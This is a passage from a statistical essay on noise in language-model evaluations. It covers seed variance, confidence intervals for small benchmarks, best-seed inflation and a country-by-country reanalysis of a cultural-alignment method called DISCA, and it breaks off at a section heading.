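The two values of $\chi^2$ come from the chi-square distribution, which describes how estimated variances vary around the true variance. For three seeds they are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. The table also gives the interval for the mean, based on Student's t distribution.

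| Seeds | True standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .52 to 6.3 times $s$ | ± 2.48 $s$ |
| 5 | .60 to 2.9 times $s$ | ± 1.24 $s$ |
| 10 | .69 to 1.8 times $s$ | ± .72 $s$ |
| 30 | .80 to 1.3 times $s$ | ± .37 $s$ |

The fourth and fifth seeds are worth running because together they halve the width of the interval for the mean and more than halve the upper limit for the standard deviation. Going from five seeds to ten narrows the interval for the mean by about another 40%.

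For DISCA, an estimate of .0002 from three seeds is compatible with a true value between .0001 and .0013. If the true value is the same for both Qwen models, combining their runs lowers the upper limit to about .0006.

These figures can be used to calculate the smallest difference that is distinguishable from noise. The difference between two single runs with independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so chance alone would produce a difference larger than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$, only 5% of the time. That threshold is about .0006 if $\sigma$ is .0002 and .0035 if it is .0013. On Qwen2.5-7B, DISCA lowered the macro MIS from .453 to .362. This improvement of .091 is 26 times the higher threshold, so controller noise cannot explain it.

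Some of the paper's smaller differences are close to these limits. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the survey profile of a randomly chosen other country, its macro MIS rose by only .0010. This is above .0006 but well below .0035, so the three seeds leave open whether controller noise could produce it. (The difference is doubtful anyway, since its interval across countries includes zero.)

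The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which doesn't hold if runs occasionally fail. Suppose one training run in three goes badly wrong, as the Greek study suggests for its own recipe. With three seeds, there is about a 30% chance that no run fails ($(2/3)^3 \approx .30$). The three scores would then lie close together, and both the noise estimate and the upper limit of its interval could be far too small.

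### Tests with few questions

A small number of questions causes a similar problem. The factor 1.96 in the usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept it for tests with thousands of questions but object that many specialised tests are too small for it. They found that with fewer than a few hundred questions, the error bars are usually far too narrow.

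A test of 30 questions shows how this happens. A model whose true accuracy is 95% has a 21% chance of answering all 30 correctly ($.95^{30} \approx .21$). Its score is then 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, and the "95% interval" runs from 100% to 100%. Summing over the probabilities of all possible scores, the interval contains the true 95% only 78% of the time. With 28 correct answers, the interval runs from 84% to an impossible upper limit of 102%.

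Bowyer and colleagues recommend switching to other methods, both frequentist and Bayesian, that are just as easy to apply. A standard frequentist option for right-or-wrong questions is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers and $z$ is 1.96. The additional terms keep the interval between 0 and 100% and its width above zero. For 28 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 79% to 98%, and for 30 out of 30, from 89% to 100%. In the example with a true accuracy of 95%, the interval contains the true value 94% of the time. A simple Bayesian method treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test and then updates on the answers. For 28 out of 30, this method gives almost the same interval, 79% to 98%.

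There is no agreed minimum number of questions for using the central limit theorem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* treats it as adequate above about 100 questions, which would include HumanEval with its 164 problems, but the objection of Bowyer and colleagues would apply to a benchmark of that size. How close the score is to 0 or 100% probably matters more than the exact cut-off. A model that solves half of the 164 problems has plenty of successes and failures for the bell curve to be a good approximation. A model with a true accuracy of 99% would solve every problem 19% of the time and again get an interval of zero width.

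The Wilson interval treats the questions as independent, so it leaves out a seed effect that all of them share. It therefore does not solve the problem of having few seeds.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose two methods each run with $S$ seeds on the same questions, and each has a seed standard deviation of $\sigma$. The mean score of each method has a variance of $\sigma^2/S$, so the difference between the means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/S}$. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level counts the difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference $\Delta$ has to be .84 standard errors above it:

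$$\Delta = (1.96 + .84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

Solving for $S$ gives the number of seeds for each method:

$$S \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a true difference as large as the seed standard deviation takes 16 seeds per method. Detecting a difference half that size takes about four times as many, or 63. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two training recipes would take 13 seeds per recipe, and a 1-point difference would take about 300.

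When the formula gives a small number of seeds, that number is too low, because the formula assumes $\sigma$ is known, while in practice it has to be estimated from the same few seeds. For a true difference of $2\sigma$, the formula gives four seeds per method, but a t test with four would detect the difference only about 65% of the time. Reaching 80% takes six. For DISCA, with $\sigma = .0002$ and a difference of .001, the formula gives less than one seed. Since one seed per method provides no estimate of the spread, several are needed in practice, whatever the formula gives.

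Estimating $\sigma$ is a bigger problem. The number of seeds depends on its square, so an error by a factor of 6.3 in $\sigma$ changes the number of seeds by a factor of 40. Across the 95% interval for the Greek standard deviation (2.3 to 27.7 points), the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference runs from 4 to about 480. A three-seed pilot can show whether an experiment needs a few seeds or too many to be feasible, but only if the difference of interest is much larger or much smaller than the noise. In less clear cases, it makes sense to run five to ten seeds before planning the rest.

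More seeds also cannot replace more questions if the claim is about questions beyond the test. In the grid-world study, variation between maps alone gives the memoryless network's score a 95% margin of 7.4 points on new maps ($1.96\sqrt{.0911/64} \approx .074$). As Reveron-Fonseca points out, no number of seeds could reduce this margin to 5 points.

### Sharing questions and random draws

A comparison of two methods is more precise if both answer the same questions and the analysis uses the difference in their scores on each one. Questions that are hard for both then have little effect on the result. In an example from Miller, where two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of .5, comparing them question by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third without adding questions.

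Sharing random draws can help in the same way. If two methods run with the same seeds and their scores across seeds have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference under one seed is

$$\text{Var}(X_s - Y_s) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

The number of seeds in the formula above is multiplied by the same factor, $1 - \rho$. With a correlation of .9, a comparison that would have needed 50 seeds per method needs 5, although adding a few is wise when the number is this small.

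The correlation is high only if both methods use the same random numbers for the same purpose. DISCA runs its random search twice for each scenario and reduces the resulting adjustment when the two searches disagree. To test this safeguard, Dao-Sy and colleagues recalculated the scores without it, using the recorded results of the same searches. The macro MIS rose on all seven models, by .0005 to .0028. With independent draws, a difference of .0005 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Because the two calculations share every random number, the difference comes entirely from the safeguard, though its size could vary somewhat with another seed.

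Giving two methods the same seed does not guarantee that their results will be correlated. Reveron-Fonseca used the same seeds for the random actions of both networks. If the actions had been independent, they would have contributed .2091 to the variance of the difference (.0778 from the network with a memory and .1313 from the other). The measured contribution was .2111, so sharing the seeds did not reduce the variance. The networks soon end up in different places, just as two language models sampled with the same seed write different texts.

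Pairing by seed can widen the confidence interval when the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across seeds. With three seeds per method, a paired analysis has only three differences, so its 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 on the standard error, compared with 2.78 for an analysis that treats the six runs as independent. It is therefore worth checking the correlation in a pilot before relying on it.

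In a comparison between DISCA and the unmodified model, only DISCA's score varies with the controller seed, because the unmodified model makes no controller draws. The variance of the difference is therefore $\sigma^2$ instead of $2\sigma^2$, so DISCA needs half as many seeds as the general formula gives, and the unmodified model needs only one run.

### Reporting the best seed

Someone who runs several seeds and reports only the best one gets an inflated score. Messing gives the expected inflation as

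$$\text{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_S)] \cdot \sigma$$

where the $Z$ values are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The expected maximum is .56 for two seeds, .85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With the 4.4-point spread from the Greek study, picking the best of three seeds would add 3.7 points on average. With DISCA's .0002, it would lower the macro MIS by less than .0002.

The seed measurements on AIME24 fit this formula well. The 7B model's scores with 16 seeds had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The expected maximum of 16 draws is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best seed should score about 10 points above average. The best score was 65.0, compared with averages of 54.4 and 55.8 in the two larger sets of runs.

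Part of the inflation can be real if the seed affects training. In the invented test with $B = .0004$ and $E/n = .00009$, the best of five trained models would score about 2.6 points above the average. About four fifths of the variance between runs comes from $B$, so the chosen model should keep about 2.1 of those points on new questions. A company that releases that model can fairly claim the 2.1 points, but researchers would be wrong to claim that the training method is 2.6 points better, because someone who trains with a new seed should expect the average.

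Picking the best run also distorts comparisons between methods. If one method is run ten times and its competitor once, the first starts with an advantage of 1.5 standard deviations. Running both equally often removes the advantage only if their scores have the same spread. Otherwise, the method whose scores vary more still benefits more from the selection.

The same calculation applies to choices other than seeds. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, and published only the highest score. For 27 equally good versions, the expected maximum is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, roughly 30% more than for ten. Messing gives 1.95 and roughly 40%. The versions probably also differed in quality, so not all of the advantage would be noise.

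### Replaying the random search

Training again with a new seed can take days. A new controller seed for DISCA can add almost no computing time, because the random search uses only a few numbers from the model, which can be saved and reused. For each scenario, the model reads the plain prompt and four prompts with character descriptions, each with the answers in both orders. Dao-Sy and colleagues measured about 0.085 seconds per scenario for Phi-4 on an H100, a data-centre processor, or about 9 minutes for all 6,200 scenarios, and nearly all of that time goes into running the model.

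If a log contains the model's preference between A and B for each prompt, anyone can repeat the rest of the method with a new seed:

1. Average the preferences of the four characters and draw 64 random shifts around that average.
2. Score each shift by how much closer it comes to the characters' preferences than the plain prompt did, with losses counting more than gains. Take a weighted average of the shifts that favours the high scores.
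3. Repeat this with 64 fresh draws, average the two results and shrink the average if they disagree.
4. Add the result to a blend of the characters' average preference and the plain prompt's preference.
5. Blend in the running average for the country, with the scenarios in their original order, and convert the result into a probability.
6. Recalculate the six rates, the MIS of each country and the macro MIS.

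This takes fewer than a million random draws per seed, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Three hundred seeds would estimate the standard deviation to within about 8%, whereas three seeds would estimate it only to within a factor of 6.3.

Dao-Sy and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. On NormAd, a test about social norms in different countries, they ran a version of the controller with three seeds on a single set of model outputs. Accuracy changed by at most .003 when the country was the only context. On the country benchmark, they used their logs to test DISCA with parts switched off, but they report only three seeds. Their logs for the two Qwen models contain all the preferences that a replay needs. The Phi-4 logs contain the characters' average but not the four separate preferences, so a replay might first require about 9 more minutes of running the model.

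Even a single run gives some information about seed noise, because DISCA performs two independent searches for each scenario. It multiplies the average of the two results by $r = \exp(-V/.04)$, where $V$ is their squared difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, $r$ averages .98, which corresponds to a $V$ of about .0007. The variance of an average of two independent results is a quarter of their expected squared difference, so here it is about .00018, and the standard deviation is about .013. DISCA divides the average by .5 and converts it into a probability with a curve whose slope is at most one quarter, so the standard deviation of the probability is at most about .007.

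Averaging over 52 scenarios reduces this to about .0009 for each attribute, and a country's MIS varies by about the same amount. Averaging over 20 countries reduces it to .0002. This rough calculation ignores the running average and any effect of the draws on the blend in step 4, but it agrees with the spread that Dao-Sy and colleagues measured across three seeds. For Qwen2.5-14B, the same steps give about .0004, which is somewhat more than the measured value, as expected when using the steepest part of the curve. Because the calculation is separate from the measurement, their agreement makes it unlikely that the three seeds gave similar results by chance. The Phi-4 log contains the results of both searches, so the same calculation could provide the missing estimate for the headline result.

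Replaying works only if the random draws happen after the model has finished running. It doesn't work for methods that sample text, because a different token changes the model's next input, or for training seeds, because a new seed changes the model itself.

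## Variation between countries

Changing the controller seed barely affects DISCA's macro MIS, but DISCA's benefit varies a lot between countries. Part of that variation comes from which scenarios each country happened to get, and another part would remain however many scenarios the test contained. Judging whether DISCA helps a particular country, or would help one outside the test, requires separating these two parts.

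### Twenty differences

For the two Qwen2.5 models, Dao-Sy and colleagues averaged over three controller seeds, then subtracted each country's MIS with DISCA from its vanilla MIS. A positive difference means DISCA brought the model closer to that country's human preferences.

| Country | 7B | 14B | Country | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | .1731 | .1351 | Mexico | .0910 | .0061 |
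| Kyrgyzstan | .1684 | .1135 | Colombia | .0775 | .0364 |
| Thailand | .1586 | .1291 | Argentina | .0764 | .0535 |
| Malaysia | .1512 | .1289 | China | .0708 | −.0051 |
| Serbia | .1473 | .0997 | Brazil | .0585 | −.0231 |
| Ethiopia | .1458 | .0388 | Japan | .0579 | .1006 |
| Myanmar | .1450 | .1489 | Indonesia | .0290 | .0481 |
| Romania | .1442 | .0947 | Vietnam | .0203 | .0711 |
| United Kingdom | .1058 | .0861 | Germany | −.0110 | .0253 |
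| United States | .1055 | .1097 | Iran | −.0648 | .0652 |

On the 7B model, the mean gain is .0925 and the standard deviation across countries is .065. DISCA helped 18 countries and made Germany and Iran worse. On the 14B model, the mean is .0731, the standard deviation is .050, and the losses are in Brazil and China. (The vanilla scores come from a separate run of the model, and a different vanilla reference gives smaller gains, especially on 14B.)

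Each number in the table is a sum of three parts:

$$d_c = \delta_c + u_c + v_c$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the true gain in country $c$, meaning the average gain over unlimited scenarios and seeds. The scenario error $u_c$ comes from testing on only 310 scenarios, and the seed error $v_c$ comes from running only three seeds. If the parts are independent, the variance between countries in the table is approximately

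$$S^2 \approx \tau^2 + w + \text{seed variance}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true gains and $w$ is the average variance of the scenario errors. Subtracting the two error variances from $S^2$ gives an estimate of $\tau^2$.

Seed noise contributes negligibly to the variation between countries. Averaging three seeds reduces a single country's seed standard deviation from about .0009 to about .0005. The standard deviation across countries is .065, more than 300 times the seed standard deviation of the macro MIS. Anyone who read the second number in ".0925 ± .065" as seed noise would therefore greatly overestimate that noise.

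### The Wilcoxon test

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the 20 differences with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. On 7B, the negative differences are those for Germany, the smallest (rank 1), and Iran, the sixth smallest (rank 6), so the sum is 7. If DISCA had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only 19 of them have a negative rank sum of 7 or less, so the p-value is 19 in 1,048,576, or about .00002.

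On 14B, the negative ranks are 1 and 3 and the p-value is lower, .000007, although the average gain is smaller. The p-value depends much more on how consistently the differences favour DISCA than on how large the gain is. The test assumes that the 20 signs are independent. If several countries always rose and fell together, there would be far fewer than a million equally likely patterns.

### Resampling countries, then scenarios

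For the size of the gain, Dao-Sy and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw 20 countries at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn country, redraw the scenarios for each moral attribute, also with replacement.
3. Recalculate the MIS of vanilla and DISCA from the same redrawn scenarios.
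4. Average over the seeds and then over the countries.

They repeated this 5,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results, which was .0762 to .1447 for the 7B model and .0399 to .0984 for the 14B model. The average gain was positive for both models in all 5,000 rounds.

Drawing whole countries keeps each country's scenarios together. If the aim is to learn about countries outside the test, treating all 6,200 scenarios as independent would give too narrow an interval because it would ignore the differences between countries. Using the same scenarios for both methods keeps the comparison paired.

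The method has two weaknesses. The 20 differences already contain scenario error, so redrawing the scenarios adds it a second time and makes the interval too wide. The bootstrap also redraws DISCA's finished decisions, although they depend on one another through each country's running average. The running average has a weight of about 63% by the 150th scenario and 93% by the last, so many late decisions are nearly the same number, and redrawing them shows little about what DISCA would have done with other scenarios. Replaying the controller on each redrawn set would fix this and would take little computation.

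### An interval that is off-centre

The midpoint of the 7B interval is .110, well above the observed mean of .0925. Random variation from 5,000 rounds of resampling is far too small to explain the .018 difference.

One possible explanation is that MIS is a distance, and random errors increase distances on average. Suppose a model is off by .30 on one attribute and exactly right on another, so its distance from the human target is .30. Errors of +.10 and −.10 on the first attribute change the distance to .40 and .20, which average .30, so they cancel out. On the second attribute, either error increases the distance to $\sqrt{.30^2 + .10^2}$, or .316.

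With six attributes, one direction points along the line and five point to the side. If resampling adds an error with variance $\sigma^2$ to each attribute's rate, the distance grows on average by about

$$\frac{5\sigma^2}{2\,\text{MIS}}$$

A method whose probabilities vary more from scenario to scenario has a larger $\sigma^2$, so its distance grows more. On 7B, vanilla's probabilities may well vary more than DISCA's, because DISCA's running average pulls its decisions together. Suppose the probabilities for one attribute have a standard deviation of .4 with vanilla and .2 with DISCA. With 52 scenarios per attribute, vanilla's $\sigma^2$ would be $.16/52$, and its average MIS of .449 would grow by about .017. DISCA's MIS of .356 would grow by about .005. The gain would then rise by .012, two thirds of the observed shift.

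On 14B, the middle of the interval is .004 below the observed mean. The formula can also produce a drop like this. If both methods have a standard deviation of .4, DISCA's distance grows slightly more because it is shorter to begin with, and the gain falls by .003. But it is unclear why the running average would even out the decisions on one model and not on the other, so the explanation needs checking. This can be done from the logs by comparing each method's average MIS over the 5,000 rounds with its original MIS.

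The original 310 scenarios are also a random sample, so the published distances are probably too long for the same reason. If unequal growth explains the whole shift, the true mean gain on 7B is nearer to .075 (.0925 − .018). A standard correction mirrors the interval around the observed mean, which gives .040 to .109, so the gain would be smaller but still clearly positive.

### How much of the country spread is real

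The direct way to estimate $w$ is to redraw the scenarios within each country and record how much that country's difference moves. The published intervals also allow a rough estimate. If every drawn country gets freshly redrawn scenarios, the variance of the bootstrap average over 20 countries is

$$\frac{1}{20}\left(\frac{19}{20}S^2 + w\right)$$

The 7B interval is .0685 wide. Dividing by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of .0175, and solving for $w$ gives .0021. The 14B interval gives the same value. The scenario error in one country's difference therefore has a standard deviation of about .046, the square root of $w$. This is plausible, because a rate averaged over 52 scenarios with a standard deviation of .3 has a standard error of .042.

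| | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between countries, $S^2$ | .0042 | .0025 |
| Scenario-error variance, $w$ | .0021 | .0021 |
| Variance of true gains, $\tau^2$ | .0021 | .0003 |
| Standard deviation of true gains, $\tau$ | .045 | .018 |
| 95% interval for $\tau$ | .017 to .083 | 0 to .056 |

About half of the variance between countries on 7B appears to be real. On 14B, scenario error alone could produce nearly all of the variance, so the country ranking in that column may be mostly noise. The intervals for $\tau$ are wide because 20 countries are too few to estimate a variance precisely. Their calculation assumes that $w$ is known.

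On 14B, DISCA gained .0061 in Mexico and lost .0051 in China. The seed error of a three-seed average is at most about .001, so three other seeds would almost certainly give the same signs. But the scenario error is about .046, more than seven times either difference, so a different set of 310 scenarios could easily reverse the signs. The data therefore don't show that DISCA reliably helps Mexico or harms China, although the seed error alone would suggest both.

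Iran's result on 7B, a loss of .0648, is 1.4 standard errors below zero, so a true gain of zero or slightly more is quite possible. The result is also 3.4 standard errors below the average gain, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. DISCA very probably works less well for Iran than for the average country on this model, but whether it does harm is uncertain. On 14B, Iran gained .0652.

### Testing many countries at once

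If DISCA had no effect in any of the 20 countries, testing each country separately at a 5% false-positive rate would still give a 64% chance of at least one false positive ($1 - .95^{20} \approx .64$, for independent tests).

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A country's difference then has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, or about .139 instead of .090. On 7B, eleven countries pass the lower threshold and eight pass the higher one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of any false finding. It keeps ten countries, adding the United Kingdom and the United States to the eight. All ten are gains, and neither loss passes even the uncorrected threshold.

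Dao-Sy and colleagues faced the same problem when they checked whether the model's four personas disagree more where vanilla is further from the human target. They calculated correlations for six attributes on two models. A few had p-values below .05, and the lowest was .016. They note that they did not adjust the p-values for the number of tests, and they do not treat these results as a pattern. The Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests would be about .004.

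These corrections reduce false claims of benefit, but they also make real harm harder to detect. Even without a correction, a test with 310 scenarios would usually miss a true loss of .05 in one country. Detecting that loss 80% of the time would require a standard error of about .018, which would take about 2,100 scenarios per country, almost seven times as many. The original benchmark has only 460 vignettes per language. The lack of a significant loss in Germany or Iran is therefore weak evidence that DISCA is safe there.

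### Partial pooling

When single-country estimates are this noisy, the other countries contain useful information. If most countries gain about .07, a country with a measured gain of .006 probably had an unlucky set of scenarios. Partial pooling makes use of this by pulling each estimate towards the average:

$$\hat\delta_c = \bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + w}\,(d_c - \bar d)$$

The fraction is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between countries. If scenario error were zero, the fraction would be 1 and each country's estimate would stay unchanged. If the true gains were all equal, it would be 0 and every estimate would be replaced by the average.

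On 7B, the fraction is about .49, so the estimates move roughly halfway to the mean. Bangladesh's estimate falls from .173 to .132, and Germany's rises from −.011 to .041. On 14B, the fraction is only .14, so the estimates move most of the way to the mean. Mexico's rises from .006 to .064 and China's from −.005 to .062, which makes the two almost indistinguishable.

Partial pooling changes Iran's 7B estimate from −.065 to .015, with a standard deviation of about .032. Under the method's assumptions, there is about a one-in-three chance that DISCA makes Iran's results worse. One of those assumptions is that, before seeing the results, there was no reason to expect a particular country to differ from the rest in a particular direction. This may not hold for Iran. In the paper's main comparison, DISCA reduced Iran's MIS on four of the seven models, but increased it on Phi-4 (from .397 to .530)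 and Gemma-4-E2B (from .514 to .630). Partial pooling could hide real harm in an unusual country, so it is best to report the original estimates as well.

### Harm behind an average gain

A macro MIS can improve while some countries get worse, because a large gain in one country can offset a loss in another. The two Qwen models and 20 countries make 40 combinations, or cells. DISCA's average gain over the 40 cells is .0828, but four cells worsened. The largest loss was .0648, for Iran on the 7B model, and Bangladesh's gain of .1731 would not help a user in Iran.

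Comparing DISCA with simpler versions of itself shows that the method with the best average result can differ from the one with the best worst-case result. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested a version that drops the random search and keeps only the four personas' average and the country's running average.

| Version | Mean gain | Cells that worsened | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DISCA | .0828 | 4 of 40 | .0648 |
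| Persona average with running average | .0869 | 5 of 40 | .0872 |
| Full DISCA without running average | .0508 | 11 of 40 | .1273 |
| Persona average alone | .0450 | 13 of 40 | .1428 |

Combining the persona average with the running average gives the highest mean gain but a larger worst loss than full DISCA. The difference between four and five worsened cells is too small to mean much. Removing the running average has a much clearer effect, nearly tripling the number of worsened cells.

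Both tail measures are sensitive to noise. China's loss of .0051 on 14B counts as a worsened cell, although it is a small fraction of the scenario error. The largest of 40 losses also tends to be exaggerated, for the same reason that the best of several seeds tends to be. If every country truly gained .0731 on 14B, scenario error would still push about one of the 20 below zero, so the two observed losses on that model are unremarkable. Under the equivalent assumption for 7B, the expected number of losses would be below 0.5, and Iran's loss would be very unlikely.

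Harm can also be hidden within a single country's score, because MIS combines six attributes. On 14B, DISCA raised the average error on age from 15.5 to 24.6 percentage points, and the age error fell in only two of the 20 countries. Improvements on species, social value and the number of lives outweighed this in the total.

The macro score can stay nearly the same while individual countries change a lot. Qwen2.5-7B had a mean gain of .091 in the paper's main comparison, a separate run with seed 42, and .0925 in the later analysis. But Japan went from a loss of .060 to a gain of .058, Germany's loss shrank from .107 to .011, and Brazil's gain fell from .168 to .059. Controller noise is far too small to cause such changes. Dao-Sy and colleagues keep the two runs apart and note that the later logs do not record which revision of the model they used. Whatever the cause, whether a country shows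 a gain or a loss in one of these tables is much less reliable than the average.

### Countries that may not be independent

The Wilcoxon test and the bootstrap treat the 20 countries as independent observations, but countries that share scenarios may not be independent. Dao-Sy and colleagues use one language per country but do not publish a list of the languages. Argentina, Colombia and Mexico presumably share Spanish, and the United Kingdom and the United States share English. Jin and colleagues note that machine translation ignores dialects, so the scenarios probably have the same wording within each group. Vanilla would then give the same answers for every country in a group, and its scores would differ between those countries only because the human targets differ.

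Combining the Spanish-speaking countries into one observation and the English-speaking countries into another leaves 17 groups. The mean gain on 7B hardly changes (.093), and the Wilcoxon p-value rises from .00002 to about .0001, so the gain remains significant when countries that share either language are not counted as independent observations.

The sharing might go further. Nine countries have similar vanilla scores in the main comparison: the United States, the United Kingdom, Romania, Serbia, Myanmar, Malaysia, Thailand, Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan. On Phi-4, their scores lie between .456 and .504, while the full range is .274 (Brazil) to .615 (Ethiopia). On Llama-3.3-70B, they lie between .814 and .873, while the full range is .521 to 1.041. This would be surprising if the model read the scenarios in eight or so different languages, because Jin and colleagues found that most models' preferences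 vary clearly with language.

The gains in these nine countries are also similar. On 7B, they average .144, compared with .050 for the other eleven countries, and their standard deviation is only .024 (.021 on 14B). If the scenario errors were independent, the standard deviation should have been at least .046, so the nine countries seem to share at least some of the error.

One explanation is that several of these countries received the same text, for example because the software fell back on English. Similar scores do not prove this, and it would contradict the paper's statement that every scenario is in the country's native language. The countries could instead have received the same scenarios in different translations, since all the vignettes come from one English set and the draw uses a fixed seed. If the logs show identical vanilla probabilities for two countries on the same scenarios,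 those countries almost certainly received the same text.

A pessimistic analysis counts the nine countries as one observation and the three Spanish-speaking countries as another. This leaves ten groups, with a mean gain of .053 on 7B, a 95% interval of .007 to .100 and a Wilcoxon p-value of .019. DISCA still appears to help on average, but the evidence is far weaker than one would infer from 18 wins out of 20. A bootstrap for this case should draw whole groups instead of single countries.

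Shared scenarios would also affect the estimate of $\tau$. An error that moves all countries by the same amount does not add to the differences between them, so subtracting the full $w$ would remove too much, and the true gains would vary more than the table indicates. The correlation of about .55 between the two models' country gains does not resolve how much they vary, because it could come from real country differences or, if both models answered the same scenarios, from shared scenario error.

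### Error in the human targets

The human targets have sampling error too, and it is larger for countries with fewer respondents. At the benchmark's minimum of 100 respondents, with 13 scenarios each, a country has about 200 answers per attribute. The standard error of a rate near .5 is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{.25}{200}} \approx .035$$

For a country with 10,000 respondents, it is .0035. These figures are calculated as if all answers were independent. One person's answers tend to be similar, so the true errors are probably somewhat larger.

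Error in the target, like scenario error, increases distances on average, so a country with few respondents tends to have a higher MIS regardless of the model. Differences in MIS between countries with small and large samples therefore partly reflect differences in the quality of the human data.

The gain from DISCA is less sensitive to error in the human target, because vanilla and DISCA are compared with the same target. If both models miss it in the same direction, a small error in the target changes both distances equally and cancels out of the gain. If they miss it in directions 60 degrees apart, an error of .035 per attribute adds an error of about .035 to the gain, nearly as much as sampling the scenarios does. Redrawing scenarios does not capture the error from the target, because the target stays fixed. A fuller bootstrap would also draw a new human target in each round, using the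 standard errors for that country.

### These 20 countries or countries in general

The right interval also depends on which countries the claim is about. If it covers only these 20, the true differences between them add no uncertainty. The only uncertainty comes from scenario error, and if those errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is $.046/\sqrt{20}$, or about .010. If the claim is about the average of a wider group of countries, the 20 are a sample from that group, and the standard error is $.065/\sqrt{20}$, or about .0145. A prediction of the gain in one further country is much less certain, because that country may differ from the average as much as the 20 differ from each other.

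| Claim about Qwen2.5-7B | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| Average of these 20 countries, on new scenarios | .072 to .113 |
| Average of countries like these | .062 to .123 |
| True gain in one further country like these | −.01 to .19 |

All three intervals use the observed mean of .0925, without the possible correction for distances that are too long, and treat the countries as independent. Scenario error shared between countries would affect the narrowest interval most. If all 20 countries had the same scenario error, averaging across countries would not reduce it, and the standard error in the first row would be .046 instead of .010.

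The two lower rows also assume that the 20 countries resemble a random sample of the countries the claim covers. They are not a random sample of the world's countries. DISCA needs data from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers about 66 countries and territories. Dao-Sy and colleagues did not test DISCA on this benchmark for countries without such data, so the results are a poor guide to those countries, even if the interval is narrow.

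Tuning could also have favoured some countries. Dao-Sy and colleagues set the controller's parameters on five of the 20 countries (Brazil, China, Germany, Japan and the United States) before running the full comparison. Overfitting to those five should have produced larger gains there than elsewhere, but their gains were smaller. On the 7B model, the five gained .056 on average and the other 15 gained .105. On the 14B model, the average gains were .041 and .084. Overfitting to the five countries is therefore unlikely to explain the overall average gain.

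## Sources of error that repeated seeds do not show

DISCA's gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in the vanilla score matters as much as an error in DISCA's score. The country analysis used one vanilla score for each Qwen2.5 model. Dao-Sy and colleagues also report a second one, and using it for Qwen2.5-14B removes most of the gain.

### Two scores for the same unmodified model

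The first vanilla score comes from a separate run of the unmodified model on the test scenarios. The second comes from the model's answers to the plain prompt in the DISCA runs, which present each scenario with that prompt as well as with the four personas.

| Model | Source of vanilla score | Vanilla MIS | DISCA MIS | Mean gain | Countries improved | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Separate run | .4488 | .3563 | .0925 | 18 of 20 | .00002 |
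| 7B | DISCA runs | .4231 | .3563 | .0668 | 15 of 20 | .0086 |
| 14B | Separate run | .4682 | .3950 | .0731 | 18 of 20 | .000007 |
| 14B | DISCA runs | .4032 | .3950 | .0082 | 10 of 20 | .39 |

The 7B result holds after the change of reference, although the gain shrinks by more than a quarter. The 14B result does not hold, because a result at least this favourable would occur 39% of the time if DISCA had no effect on that model.

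More controller seeds would not have exposed the problem, because neither vanilla score depends on the controller seed. Even the reduced gain of .0082 is about 40 times DISCA's seed standard deviation of .0002, so new seeds would almost certainly give a positive average again on the same scenarios. The gain is doubtful because only half of the countries improved. If the scenario error is about as large with this reference as with the other, it alone gives the mean a standard error of about .010, which is larger than the gain. The data are therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

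Dao-Sy and colleagues do not explain why the two references differ. The references may have been scaled differently. In a DISCA run, the software averages the model's preference over both answer orders, then divides it by 4 for species, 3.5 for gender and 1.5 for the other attributes. Their description of vanilla decoding includes neither step. If the separate run skipped the division, its probabilities would be more extreme, which tends to raise MIS. Comparing the logs could settle this, because the preferences in one set would then be about four times those in the other for species and about 1.5 times for age. The two sets of answers could also come from different prompts or model versions.

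Until someone finds the cause, the reference from the DISCA runs is better for judging what the personas and the search contribute, because both scores start from the same model outputs. The separate run may be closer to what a user would get without DISCA, but only if it used the same model and prompts. Dao-Sy and colleagues report the second reference only for the two Qwen2.5 models, so how much of Phi-4's gain of .108 it would remove is unknown.

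### Less extreme probabilities

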